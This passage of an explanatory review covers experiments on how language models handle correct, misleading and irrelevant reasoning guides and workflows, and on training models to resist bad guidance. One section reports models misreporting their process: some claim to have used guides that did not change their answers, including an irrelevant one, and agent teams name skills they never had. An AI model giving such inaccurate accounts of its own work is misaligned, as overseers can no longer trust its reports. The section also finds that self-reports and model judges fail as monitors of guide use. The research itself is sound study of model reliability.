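| GPT-5-mini | 100 | −1 | −19 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 39 | +49 | +46 | 56 | 52 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29 | +52 | +50 | 56 | 54 | 10 |

The reversed rule clearly harmed only GPT-5-mini. The model solved essentially every problem without a guide, but the misleading guide lowered its score by 19 points, or about 57 problems. Hu and colleagues ran each condition only once, but chance probably doesn't explain the drop, because none of the other five guides changed more than about 1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's answers. The misleading guide did not mislead the model every time, since it still got 81 per cent of the problems right.

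The GPT-5.4 models showed the opposite pattern. Both scored below chance without a guide and improved greatly with either version. Every answer was a valid "true" or "false", so unreadable replies don't explain the low baselines. A preference for one word doesn't explain them either, since always answering "false" would score 50 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini answered "false" to 123 of the 150 problems where "true" was correct, but to only 59 of the 150 where "false" was correct. Hu and colleagues consider this consistent with the side chains, which always point to the wrong answer. On 200 shallower problems without traps, both models answered every problem correctly with no guide.

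The models may also have done little reasoning before they answered. OpenAI's reference pages for *GPT-5.4 mini* and *GPT-5.4 nano* give "none" as the default reasoning effort, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* warns that prompting is important at that setting. Hu and colleagues don't report which setting they used. If it was the default, the guide may have supplied a method that the models would otherwise have worked out themselves.

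Qwen2.5 14B also gained from both versions, by 17 and 15 points. The other eight models scored about the same with the misleading guide as with the correct one, but even the correct guide changed their scores by at most 5 points. Their results are less informative, because a model that ignored every guide would produce the same pattern.

High reliance in those eight models doesn't show that they were following the guide. Qwen2.5 7B changed 29 per cent of its answers with the correct guide and 44 per cent with the irrelevant one. A model that guessed afresh each time would change half its answers, and this model's baseline of 48 per cent is close to guessing. Much of what the formula counts as reliance is therefore probably instability, which any change to the prompt can set off. The irrelevant guide gives a rough measure of that instability, and for all eight models it changed about as many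 answers as the correct guide, or more.

For Qwen2.5 14B, the correct guide produced about 69 helpful flips and 18 harmful ones. The irrelevant guide changed slightly more answers, but those changes were split almost evenly between helpful and harmful.

In mathematics, no model had a drop like GPT-5-mini's. The misleading guide changed the six models' accuracy by between −2 and +5 points, and GPT-5-mini's did not change. This is weak evidence that models are safer from bad advice in mathematics, because Hu and colleagues made sure that the reversed rule led to a wrong answer in the logic problems but did not do the equivalent in mathematics. An error in the guide may not affect the answer to a competition problem, and many of these problems can be solved without a guide. Even the correct guide never changed accuracy by more than 3 points.

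### Did the models use the guide selectively?

Hu and colleagues designed the misleading condition to distinguish following a procedure literally from using it selectively, and they describe the results as consistent with "selective application or over-extension". Selective use reasonably describes what the GPT-5.4 models and Qwen2.5 14B did, since these models got nearly all the benefit of the sound steps and little of the harm from the reversed one.

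The scores don't show whether these models recognised the bad line and rejected it. The line permits reversal without requiring it. In the example about Sam, a model that starts from "Sam is a lorpus" reaches "loud" in two steps and needs no others, so it can finish the problem without using the line, even if it would accept the line as sound. The rest of the guide also describes one-way deduction, so a model that followed most of the text would tend to reason in the right direction.

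GPT-5-mini's result is ambiguous for a similar reason. The model may have accepted the line as true, or it may have treated it as a rule of an artificial puzzle, where the words are invented and nothing in the real world contradicts the rules. In the second case, it mistook an advisory procedure for a task rule, which would be a fairly odd mistake because accepting the line makes Sam both loud and not loud.

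What a model writes would be better evidence that it has noticed an error. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave thirteen models partial solutions to school mathematics problems, each containing a false calculation, and asked them to finish. In one problem, the partial solution gave 42 plus 14 buttons as 54. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 without mentioning the error. In another, the partial solution gave 40 minus 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, recalculated it as 33 and finished correctly.

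Mistral Large fell between the two. Given the same 89, it first proposed to review the partial solution and correct any mistakes, then used 33 without ever pointing out what had been wrong. Over 100 problems, false calculations cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 98 to 73 per cent and Mistral Large's from 97 to 89, while Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 97. A wrong sum in a half-finished solution is harder to avoid than an optional rule because the next step usually depends on it, so a model's failure to mention the error is more revealing.

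Hu and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for signs that a model had used the guide, but not for signs that it had caught the error. They could have asked each model separately whether the guide was valid, much as Jaiswal and colleagues did with wrong diagnoses. They could also have written problems that the sound steps don't settle and allowed "cannot tell" as an answer. A model that reversed the rule would then give a definite answer when the correct one was "cannot tell".

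There are other reasons not to generalise far from the table. Six of the models are open ones with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other six are OpenAI's nano and mini versions, so the results don't cover the strongest models available even in mid-2026. The misleading guide contains only one error, worded one way, whereas a workflow with several wrong steps gives a model fewer correct ones to work with. Hu and colleagues also did not vary the guide's claimed authority or its position in the prompt.

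### The procedure matters more than its name

The GPT-5.4 models improved so much that they are good for testing which part of the guide caused the improvement. The table gives the number of helpful and harmful flips among the 300 logic problems.

| Version | GPT-5.4-nano, helpful | GPT-5.4-nano, harmful | GPT-5.4-mini, helpful | GPT-5.4-mini, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 150 | 8 | 169 | 6 |
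| Name swap | 136 | 8 | 155 | 4 |
| Content swap | 26 | 6 | 19 | 22 |

Rewording the guide or giving it the wrong name preserved the improvement, though the wrong name produced slightly fewer helpful flips. When Hu and colleagues kept the name "Forward Chaining" but replaced the steps, most of the improvement disappeared. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy rose 49 points with the correct guide but only 7 with the replaced steps, and GPT-5.4-mini's gain of 52 points became a loss of 1. Qwen2.5 14B showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, gaining 14 points with the reworded guide, 16 with the wrong name and 1 with the replaced steps.

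So these models were responding to the steps and not merely to the title. The replacement procedure was also sensible, since checking whether the opposite of an answer follows from the facts is a good way to test a deduction, and the models had the same facts and rules to use. It is therefore unlikely that just any sensible-looking advice about logic would have produced the improvement. One possible reason for the difference is that contradiction checking needs a first answer to start from, and these two models' first answers were usually wrong.

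The same comparison is not very informative for the models that the correct guide didn't help, because they had no improvement to keep or lose. With the content swap, Qwen2.5 7B changed 42 answers from wrong to right and 46 from right to wrong, and GPT-4.1-nano changed 54 and 63. Around a third of each model's answers changed, but its accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points. Given how these two models reacted to the irrelevant guide, most of those changes were probably unrelated to contradiction checking.

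### Models' reports of what they used

After each answer, Hu and colleagues sent the model a separate message asking which of the supplied guides it had used and telling it not to revise its answer. With the correct guide, the models reported using it on 97 to 100 per cent of the logic problems. Removing the guide changed between 1 and 56 per cent of their answers. GPT-5-mini reported using the guide every time, although its answer was nearly always the same without it.

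Hu and colleagues call it "performative use" when a model reports using a guide that did not change its answer. The term is harsher than the evidence supports. A model that reasons forwards from the facts is doing what the guide describes, even if it would have done the same without the guide, so it can fairly say that it used forward chaining. On the 200 easy problems without traps, eight models were right every time with and without the guide, yet they still reported using it. One would expect that report from a model that took the question to be about its method, although it looks bad on the reliance measure.

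The irrelevant guide is a fairer test, because there was no good reason to use it. GPT-5.4-mini reported using it on every problem and GPT-4.1-nano on 96 per cent, while Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-5-mini never reported using it. GPT-5.4-mini's reports are hard to defend, because its accuracy was no different with the guide and only a tenth of its answers changed.

Hu and colleagues also describe the reverse case, "silent uptake", in which a guide changes the answer but the model does not report using it. In their example, Qwen2.5 14B wrongly answered "false" without a guide, correctly answered "true" with the irrelevant guide, then listed that guide as unused. This may not be concealment either, because the irrelevant guide changed 31 per cent of this model's answers but raised its accuracy by only 1 point. The changed answer could easily be due to instability, in which case "unused" is correct.

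They then asked whether anything visible in a single run could show that its answer depended on the guide. Removing the guide changed about 34 per cent of answers across 3,600 logic runs, so flagging runs at random would be right about 34 per cent of the time. They compared four signals with that baseline.

| Signal | Share of runs flagged (%) | Share of flagged runs in which the answer changed (%) | Share of changed answers it found (%) |
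|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own report | 95 | 32 | 90 |
| The phrase "forward chain" in its reasoning | 7 | 37 | 8 |
| Similarity between its reasoning and the guide | 49 | 31 | 45 |
| Another language model's judgement | 76 | 31 | 69 |

None of the four methods was much better than flagging answers at random. The models' own reports flagged 90 per cent of the changed answers, but only because they flagged nearly every answer. Asking for the report in the same reply as the answer made no real difference, and claims of use stayed at 98 to 100 per cent.

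Some of this failure is unavoidable. If many answers changed because the model was unstable, the guide did not meaningfully influence them, so neither an honest report nor a careful reader could have identified them. The figures are strong evidence that these signals can't replace a comparison with and without the guide, but weaker evidence that models misreport how they reason.

Some runs used teams, in which copies of a model took separate roles, such as collecting the facts, applying the rules and checking the result. When no member had a guide, the teams still named a skill or a supplier of one in 59 to 100 per cent of logic problems, depending on the model. Not every case is an invented guide, because the count includes any name, and teams sometimes gave generic ones such as "logical reasoning". But teams evidently often name a skill when a form asks which ones they used, even if they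 had none.

### Earlier experiments with invalid worked examples

Several years before BackroomBench, researchers studying chain-of-thought prompting found that bad reasoning in a prompt could do surprisingly little harm. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains a few solved problems with the working written out, and the model solves a new problem the same way.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the reasoning steps so that they made no sense but still ended in the right answer. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid steps add 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtract 35 to get 39. The invalid steps start with the 10 more chocolates that the sister had, add 35 to get 45, then subtract an unexplained 6 to get 39.

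Researchers tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on 800 school mathematics problems. It solved 15.4 per cent after examples that gave only answers, 48.5 per cent after examples with sound working and 39.5 per cent after examples with invalid working. Compared with answers alone, sound working therefore raised the score by 33 percentage points and invalid working raised it by 24. The model solved 196 problems with one kind of working but not the other, including 62 that it solved only with the invalid kind.

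When the model got the right answer after invalid examples, its own working was almost always sound. Wang, Min and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to solve such problems in training, and that the examples mostly showed it what a solution should look like. But the working in each example still had to relate to its question. When it was about different people and numbers, the score fell to 11 per cent, lower than when the examples included no working.

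Other teams soon found much the same. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) found that on 23 harder tasks, examples with invalid reasoning worked nearly as well on average as examples with valid reasoning, though they could afford to test only one model, OpenAI's Codex. They also found unnoticed mistakes in the published worked examples for at least three of the tasks. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023), GPT-4 solved 89.8 per cent of school mathematics problems after valid examples and 89.5 per cent after invalid ones. The same paper reports little change for ChatGPT on PrOntoQA, the set of made-up-word logic problems that BackroomBench imitates. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4 decoded simple ciphers about as well after a demonstration full of errors as after a correct one.

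Later work has narrowed the finding considerably. Most of the early experiments left the final answers correct, which may have mattered more than it seemed. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) supplied small models with reasoning followed by an answer line and corrupted each separately. With bad reasoning and a correct answer line, a model with 3 billion parameters was right 95 per cent of the time. With good reasoning and a wrong answer line, it was right only 40 per cent of the time, and a model with 8 billion parameters did no better, at 35 per cent. This suggests that the early experiments tested bad steps under favourable conditions, but it doesn't overturn their results, because the answer to another problem is a much weaker hint than the answer to the question at hand.

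A model's familiarity with a task also affects how easily false reasoning steps mislead it. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, asked GPT-3.5 to add numbers in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. When they inserted false steps into three worked examples without changing the final answers, accuracy fell from 46.4 to 13.1 per cent. This fits the 2022 explanation, because a model that has rarely seen base-9 sums has less training to draw on and needs to get the method from the examples.

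The number of examples matters too. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division throughout the examples' working. Accuracy on school mathematics hardly changed with four or five of these examples, but fell by half with 40. It also fell by half on questions about dates with 40 examples whose working contained shifted dates.

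Stronger models may rely less on worked examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5 models did as well when told to reason step by step as when given examples. Replacing half the text of the examples with "XXX" usually did little damage, especially to the largest model's performance. But *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length sometimes copy steps from an example that resembles the question. In one case, the example and the question both used the digits 1 to 8, and the model split the digits into two groups as the example had, though that method did not fit the question.

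The 2022 explanation accounts for part of the BackroomBench results. Most of the twelve models probably had their own way of doing these deductions, good or bad, and no version of the guide changed it much. But the explanation does not account for the GPT-5.4 models' results. If the guide had only shown them what a solution should look like, contradiction checking should have helped them nearly as much as forward chaining, but it hardly helped at all.

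The GPT-5-mini result fits even less well. Being able to solve a problem is supposed to protect a model from bad examples, but GPT-5-mini could already solve these problems and still lost almost a fifth of them to one reversed rule. This may be because the error was in a rule rather than a worked example. A worked example shows how someone solved a different problem, whereas a rule in a guide applies directly to the current one, so a model trained to follow instructions has more reason to follow it. Testing this would require putting the same reversed inference into a worked example, which BackroomBench does not do.

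## Good, bad and mixed workflows for the same task

Errors in a workflow are harder to avoid than the one reversed rule in BackroomBench, because later steps usually build on them. Wang and colleagues study such errors with Box²-Bench, which gives a model the same task with a sound workflow, a misleading one, a sound one that stops partway, one that turns bad partway, or no workflow.

The workflows are advisory, and the models see only the steps, with no warning that some may be wrong.

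### Five conditions and four differences

Each full workflow has eight steps. In the main version of the test, the change comes after step 4.

| Condition | Steps 1–4 | Steps 5–8 |
|---|---|---|
| No workflow | None | None |
| Good | Sound | Sound |
| Partial | Sound | None |
| Mixed | Sound | Misleading |
| Bad | Vague preparation | Misleading |

Wang and colleagues subtract the scores from one another to get four effects. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, solved 23 of 30 mathematics problems with no workflow, 25 with the good workflow, 24 with the partial one, 13 with the mixed one and 10 with the bad one.

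| Effect | Formula | Problems | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of good guidance (Δuse) | Good − None | 25 − 23 = +2 | +6.7 |
| Robustness to bad guidance (Δbad) | Bad − None | 10 − 23 = −13 | −43.3 |
| Recovery when guidance stops (Δstop) | Partial − Good | 24 − 25 = −1 | −3.3 |
| Recovery when guidance turns bad (Δswitch) | Mixed − Partial | 13 − 24 = −11 | −36.7 |

The last formula subtracts the score for Partial instead of Good to isolate the effect of adding bad steps. The mixed workflow lacks four of the good workflow's sound steps and adds four bad ones, so either change could explain a lower score. The partial workflow lacks the same four sound steps, so it differs from the mixed one only in having no bad steps.

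### How to build a bad workflow

A language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, wrote the workflows in pairs, first eight helpful steps and then eight bad ones to match. In mathematics, step 1 of the bad workflow restates the problem accurately, and steps 2 to 4 lead towards a mistake without doing any useful work. Step 5 makes the mistake. Steps 6 to 8 build on it, often with a check that passes because it relies on the same mistake.

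Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed every pair. It rejected workflows that gave away the answer and, in mathematics, errors that left the answer unchanged. Wang and colleagues avoided obvious slips because a capable model might notice one and not use the workflow. They also required steps 5 to 8 of the bad workflow to make sense after steps 1 to 4 of the good one, since the mixed workflow joins those steps.

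One example is a problem from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students. The task is to count the rearrangements of the numbers 1 to 6 that put every number back where it started when applied six times. Any rearrangement splits into cycles. For example, 1 may move to 2's place, 2 to 3's and 3 to 1's, which is a cycle of length 3. The order of a rearrangement is the fewest times it must be applied to put every number back. Applying it six times works exactly when the order divides 6, so the order can be 1, 2, 3 or 6.

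The steps below are invented, but the mistake in step 5 is one that Wang and colleagues describe in a workflow for this problem.

| Step | Good workflow | Bad workflow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restate the problem as counting rearrangements of six numbers. | Restate what the problem asks for. |
| 2 | Describe each rearrangement by its cycle lengths. | Plan to sort rearrangements into types. |
| 3 | Note that six repeats work if the order divides 6. | Recall what the order of a rearrangement means. |
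| 4 | List the types whose cycles all have length 1, 2, 3 or 6. | Plan to use the order to decide which types count. |
| 5 | Count the rearrangements of each type. | Keep only the types whose order equals 6. |
| 6 | Make sure the list includes the rearrangement that moves nothing. | Count the rearrangements of each remaining type. |
| 7 | Check the total by counting the ones that fail. | Check that each type returns for the first time after six repeats. |
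| 8 | Report the total. | Report the total. |

The good workflow gives 396, the answer in *2026 AIME I Problem 7*, from LIVE by Po-Shen Loh. Of the 720 rearrangements, 324 fail because they contain a cycle of length 4 or 5. The bad workflow gives 240 because it counts only the 120 rearrangements with a single cycle of length 6 and the 120 with cycles of lengths 3, 2 and 1. It misses 156 valid ones, including the one that moves nothing. Step 7 doesn't catch this because it tests for the wrong condition.

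Wang and colleagues' mixed workflow for this problem had the correct condition in its early steps but replaced "divides 6" with "equals 6" in later ones. Qwen3-4B detected the inconsistency but still followed the later steps. It got the right answer in one of 16 attempts with this workflow.

*Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers faults closer to everyday ones, such as incomplete or outdated guidance for navigation, cooking and games.

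### Results on four kinds of task

Wang and colleagues tested three models on mathematics, programming (DeepSWE), web search (BrowseComp) and office tasks done with software tools, such as updating records and sending notifications (AutomationBench). The table shows scores in per cent and the effect of the bad workflow in percentage points.

| Task and model | None | Good | Partial | Mixed | Bad | Bad − None |
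|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76.7 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 43.3 | 33.3 | −43.3 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.7 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 | −10.0 |
| Mathematics, GLM 5.2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 56.7 | 40.0 | −40.0 |
| Code, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.0 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 50.0 | −10.0 |
| Code, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 13.3 | −13.3 |
| Code, GLM 5.2 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 20.0 | −3.3 |
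| Search, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 46.7 | 46.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 | −10.0 |
| Search, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.0 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 10.0 | −10.0 |
| Search, GLM 5.2 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 10.0 | −3.3 |
| Tool use, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.4 | 80.3 | 84.8 | 77.4 | 65.6 | −8.8 |
| Tool use, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.3 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 70.4 | 57.3 | −12.0 |
| Tool use, GLM 5.2 | 45.6 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 54.2 | 43.2 | −2.3 |

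Bad workflows lowered the score in all twelve pairings of model and task, by 2.3 to 43.3 points. Good workflows raised it in eight pairings, made no difference in three and lowered it in one.

Wang and colleagues prepared only 30 tasks of each kind. Every score for mathematics, code and search is a multiple of one thirtieth, so one task is worth 3.3 points. The tool-use scores aren't multiples of one thirtieth, probably because a model can get partial credit.

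In mathematics, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 13 fewer problems with the bad workflow and GLM 5.2 solved 12 fewer. Chance is unlikely to explain drops that large. But the other seven drops in mathematics, code and search were one to four tasks each. If three answers change and each is equally likely to get better or worse, all three will change in the same direction a quarter of the time. All twelve pairings moved in the same direction, which is stronger evidence, although they aren't fully independent because the three models worked on the same tasks with the same workflows.

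A small drop in points can still be a large share of a model's score without a workflow. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved eight programming tasks with no workflow and half as many with the bad one. GLM 5.2 solved only four search tasks with no workflow, so it could not have lost more than four.

The evidence that good workflows helped the models is weaker. Outside tool use, the five improvements total eight additional tasks solved, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved two fewer programming tasks with the good workflow than without it. In tool use, the gains were 5.9, 13.7 and 16.8 points.

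The two largest drops in Wang and colleagues' study were in mathematics, but mathematics showed almost no drop in BackroomBench. This is probably because only Wang and colleagues made sure that each error changed the answer.

### When good steps turn bad

The mixed workflow scored below the partial one in ten of the twelve pairings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the early steps lead models to rely on the guidance, and that models keep relying on it when it turns bad. They call this inertia.

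The scores support the weaker claim that models follow bad steps that come after good ones, but the good steps may not be the reason. If good steps made models more trusting, bad steps should do more damage after good steps than after uninformative ones. The bad workflow allows this comparison because its first four steps contain little useful information. In eight pairings, the bad steps did less damage after good steps (Mixed minus Partial) than the whole bad workflow did (Bad minus None). The damage was equal in two pairings, and was greater after good steps only for DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2 in tool use.

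This doesn't rule out inertia. The good steps also help with the task and give the model facts to check later steps against, and those benefits could hide some extra trust in the later steps.

Comparing Mixed with no workflow is more useful for someone deciding whether to keep a workflow with a suspect second half. In tool use, all three models scored 1.1 to 8.6 points higher with the mixed workflow than with none. In mathematics, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved ten fewer problems with the mixed workflow than with none, and GLM 5.2 solved seven fewer. The first four steps seem to provide most of the benefit of a good workflow, since Partial matched or beat Good in nine of the twelve pairings.

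Models adjust their reliance quite well when they can see how a source has performed. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave models short histories of a partner's successes and failures, then asked them to choose between actions such as delegating, checking and helping. The best action differed between the two histories in some of the 36 pairs and stayed the same in the rest. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash correctly changed or kept their choice in every pair.

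The models did not always switch to the best action. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep a basic contract if the partner succeeded and move to a performance contract if the partner failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 instead chose the performance contract after a success and a guaranteed contract after a failure. They responded to the evidence but paid for too much protection both times.

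A Box² workflow comes with no record of success or failure, so a model can find out that step 5 is wrong only by checking it against the task. What looks like inertia may therefore often be a failure to notice the error. The task also stays the same throughout, unlike in cases where a rule was sound until the payoffs changed.

### Larger models lost more

Wang and colleagues also compared Qwen models of different sizes on the 30 AIME problems and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a product that fits a request. For AIME, each model answered every problem eight times, and its most common answer counted. For WebShop, each model tried each of 500 tasks once, with at most 14 actions per task. One WebShop task is worth 0.2 points, so the WebShop results are much more precise than the AIME results.

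In these tests the change came after two, four or six steps, and the Partial and Mixed columns show averages across the three versions. All scores are percentages.

| Test and model | None | Good | Partial | Mixed | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, Qwen3-0.6B | 16.7 | 23.3 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 20.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 66.7 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| AIME, Qwen3-8B | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.4 | 74.4 | 50.0 |
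| WebShop, Qwen3.5-4B | 20.8 | 35.8 | 33.3 | 30.2 | 15.2 |
| WebShop, Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2 | 35.6 | 32.7 | 32.6 | 15.4 |
| WebShop, Qwen3.5-27B | 28.6 | 40.8 | 39.0 | 39.5 | 17.2 |

Good workflows helped in all six cases. On WebShop, the three models solved 28, 49 and 57 fewer tasks with the bad workflow than unaided, from the smallest model to the largest. The larger models solved more tasks unaided, but that explains only part of the difference, because the drops were 27, 39 and 40 per cent of each model's unaided total. On AIME, Qwen3-4B solved six fewer problems with the bad workflow and Qwen3-8B solved eight fewer. Qwen3-0.6B solved one more, but it had solved only five unaided.

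WebShop also provides the best evidence against inertia. Qwen3.5-27B completed 191 tasks with two good steps followed by six bad ones, 178 with the two good steps alone, and 86 with eight bad steps. The two good steps made the six bad ones harmless, possibly because they settled what the model would search for. On AIME, however, Qwen3-4B solved seven fewer problems when six bad steps followed two good ones than with the two good steps alone.

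### Training on bad workflows

Wang and colleagues then tried to teach models to resist bad workflows but still use good ones. They trained Qwen3-4B for AIME and Qwen3.5-9B for WebShop in two stages, both using only bad workflows. Good workflows appeared only in the tests.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a given response. The model saw a problem with a bad workflow, and the response to reproduce was a correct solution. If the rearrangement problem had been in the training data, the model would have seen the bad steps from the table and learned to write a solution that reaches 396. The quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss, is:

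loss = −average of log P(correct solution | problem, bad workflow)

P is the probability that the model gives to the correct solution after reading the problem and the bad workflow. Good workflows don't appear in the formula. When the workflow is bad, a model that checks every workflow and rejects the bad ones can give the correct solution the same probability as a model that ignores all workflows. Their losses are then identical, so the training doesn't favour the selective model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that any continued use of good workflows has to come from how the training generalises.

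The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. For each mathematics problem, the model made 16 attempts with a bad workflow in its prompt. A correct answer earned a reward R of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, whether or not the attempt followed the workflow. Wang and colleagues then compared each attempt with the others on the same problem:

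advantage = (R − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 get the same reward, comparing them provides no training signal, so Wang and colleagues dropped those problems, leaving 111. For WebShop, they used 139 tasks and took the shop's own score, from 0 to 1, as the reward.

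The table gives the results in per cent. "SFT" is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and "SFT + RL" is the model after both stages.

| Test and model | None | Good | Partial | Mixed | Bad | Good − None | Bad − None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, before training | 66.7 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 66.7 | 46.7 | +13.3 | −20.0 |
| AIME, SFT | 73.3 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 70.0 | 66.7 | −3.3 | −6.7 |
| AIME, SFT + RL | 73.3 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 74.4 | 56.7 | +6.7 | −16.7 |
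| WebShop, before training | 25.2 | 35.6 | 32.7 | 32.6 | 15.4 | +10.4 | −9.8 |
| WebShop, SFT | 30.8 | 33.6 | 32.7 | 31.9 | 30.2 | +2.8 | −0.6 |
| WebShop, SFT + RL | 32.0 | 34.8 | 33.7 | 33.1 | 30.8 | +2.8 | −1.2 |

### How much did the training achieve?

Wang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning made the models more robust, and that reinforcement learning then restored some use of good workflows while keeping part of that robustness. The claim about reinforcement learning is weak on AIME.

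After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B solved 22 AIME problems with no workflow, 21 with the good one and 20 with the bad one, as one would expect if it had learned to ignore workflows. After reinforcement learning, it solved 22, 24 and 17, so it was responding to both kinds again. With the bad workflow, it solved six fewer problems than with no workflow before any training, two fewer after supervised fine-tuning and five fewer after reinforcement learning. Training therefore reduced the penalty only from 20.0 points to 16.7, a difference of one problem. The model solved three more problems with the bad workflow than it had before training, but it also solved two more with no workflow.

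With only thirty problems, a difference of one problem between conditions means very little. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) reports a margin of about 8 points either way on one model's AIME 2026 score, even though the model answered each problem 32 times. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) lists spreads of roughly 3 to 7 points for most models on the 2024 and 2025 exams. Using the same problems in every condition removes only some of this variation.

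On AIME, the gap between Mixed and Partial went from −14.4 points before training to +1.1 after both stages. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can now recover when guidance turns bad, but half of the improvement came from the model getting worse with sound guidance. Each condition has 90 results across the three change points. After both stages, the model solved seven more with mixed workflows than before training, and seven fewer with partial ones.

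The WebShop results support the training much more strongly. Compared with having no workflow, the bad workflow reduced the number of tasks Qwen3.5-9B completed by 49 before training, three after supervised fine-tuning and six after both stages. However, training also reduced the gain from the good workflow from 52 tasks to 14. Some of that reduction may be harmless, because the trained model completed 34 more tasks without a workflow than before and may no longer have needed the advice. But it also completed slightly fewer tasks with the good workflow than before training, 174 against 178.

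It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from seeing bad workflows. The correct solutions in the mathematics training data came from the larger Qwen3-8B, and learning from them could improve Qwen3-4B's mathematics with or without a workflow in the prompt. A third model, trained on the same solutions without workflows, would have helped separate the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

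Reinforcement learning on bad workflows has the same problem as the supervised stage. A model that ignores all workflows can earn the same reward as one that rejects only the bad ones, so this training doesn't reward the model for using good workflows again.

Wang and colleagues also tried a reward that subtracts the model's average score on the same task without a workflow. The results were similar. On AIME, the model solved three fewer problems with the bad workflow than with none, compared with five fewer under the ordinary reward. On WebShop, it completed nine more tasks with the bad workflow than with none, although its score without a workflow was lower than under the ordinary reward. The similarity is unsurprising because the model makes several attempts at each task and the new reward subtracts the same number from all of them, so their ranking stays the same.

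### Training on good and bad context together

The obvious remedy is to include good guidance in training. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, using hints instead of workflows. They presented each of 1,000 questions in four ways: alone, with a hint towards a wrong answer, with a hint towards the right answer, and with irrelevant text. The hints were written as, for example, a forum reply or a note from an answer key.

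Each training pair contained one correct response and one that had followed a wrong hint, and the models learned to prefer the correct one. One version of the training used only prompts with wrong hints. The other used the same pairs of responses but divided them equally among the four kinds of prompt. The table gives percentage accuracy on the test questions.

| Model and training | Question alone | Wrong hint | Right hint | Irrelevant text |
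|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, wrong hints only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, all four | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, wrong hints only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, all four | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 |

Training Llama-3.2-3B only on wrong hints made it much worse at using right ones. Sun and colleagues call this blanket distrust, but the model seems to have learned to go against hints rather than ignore them, because it scored 14 points lower with a right hint than with no hint. A model that ignored hints would score about the same in both cases.

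Balanced training protected against wrong hints almost as well as one-sided training and avoided this damage in both models. One-sided training did much less harm to Qwen3-4B, so the harm may depend heavily on the model. Balanced prompts alone were not enough to prevent the damage. When Sun and colleagues used all four kinds of prompt but trained Llama-3.2-3B only to reproduce correct responses, its accuracy with right hints fell from 78.5 to 73.5 per cent.

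A hint that points to an answer is simpler than a workflow, because the model can compare it directly with its own answer. Wang and colleagues did not try training on both good and bad workflows.

### Messages from other agents

Wang and colleagues also tested whether training on workflows changed how models treat other kinds of information, starting with messages from other agents. They adapted a setting from *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) in which agents bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, so an agent can earn money by leaving the problem in a state that others want to continue from.

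In the adapted version, four agents running on the same model work on each of the 30 AIME problems in five consecutive episodes, 150 in total. A repair is when an agent changes a wrong answer to a right one after seeing another agent's work, and a corruption is the reverse.

| Model | Episodes solved | Repairs | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27 | 2 | 2 |
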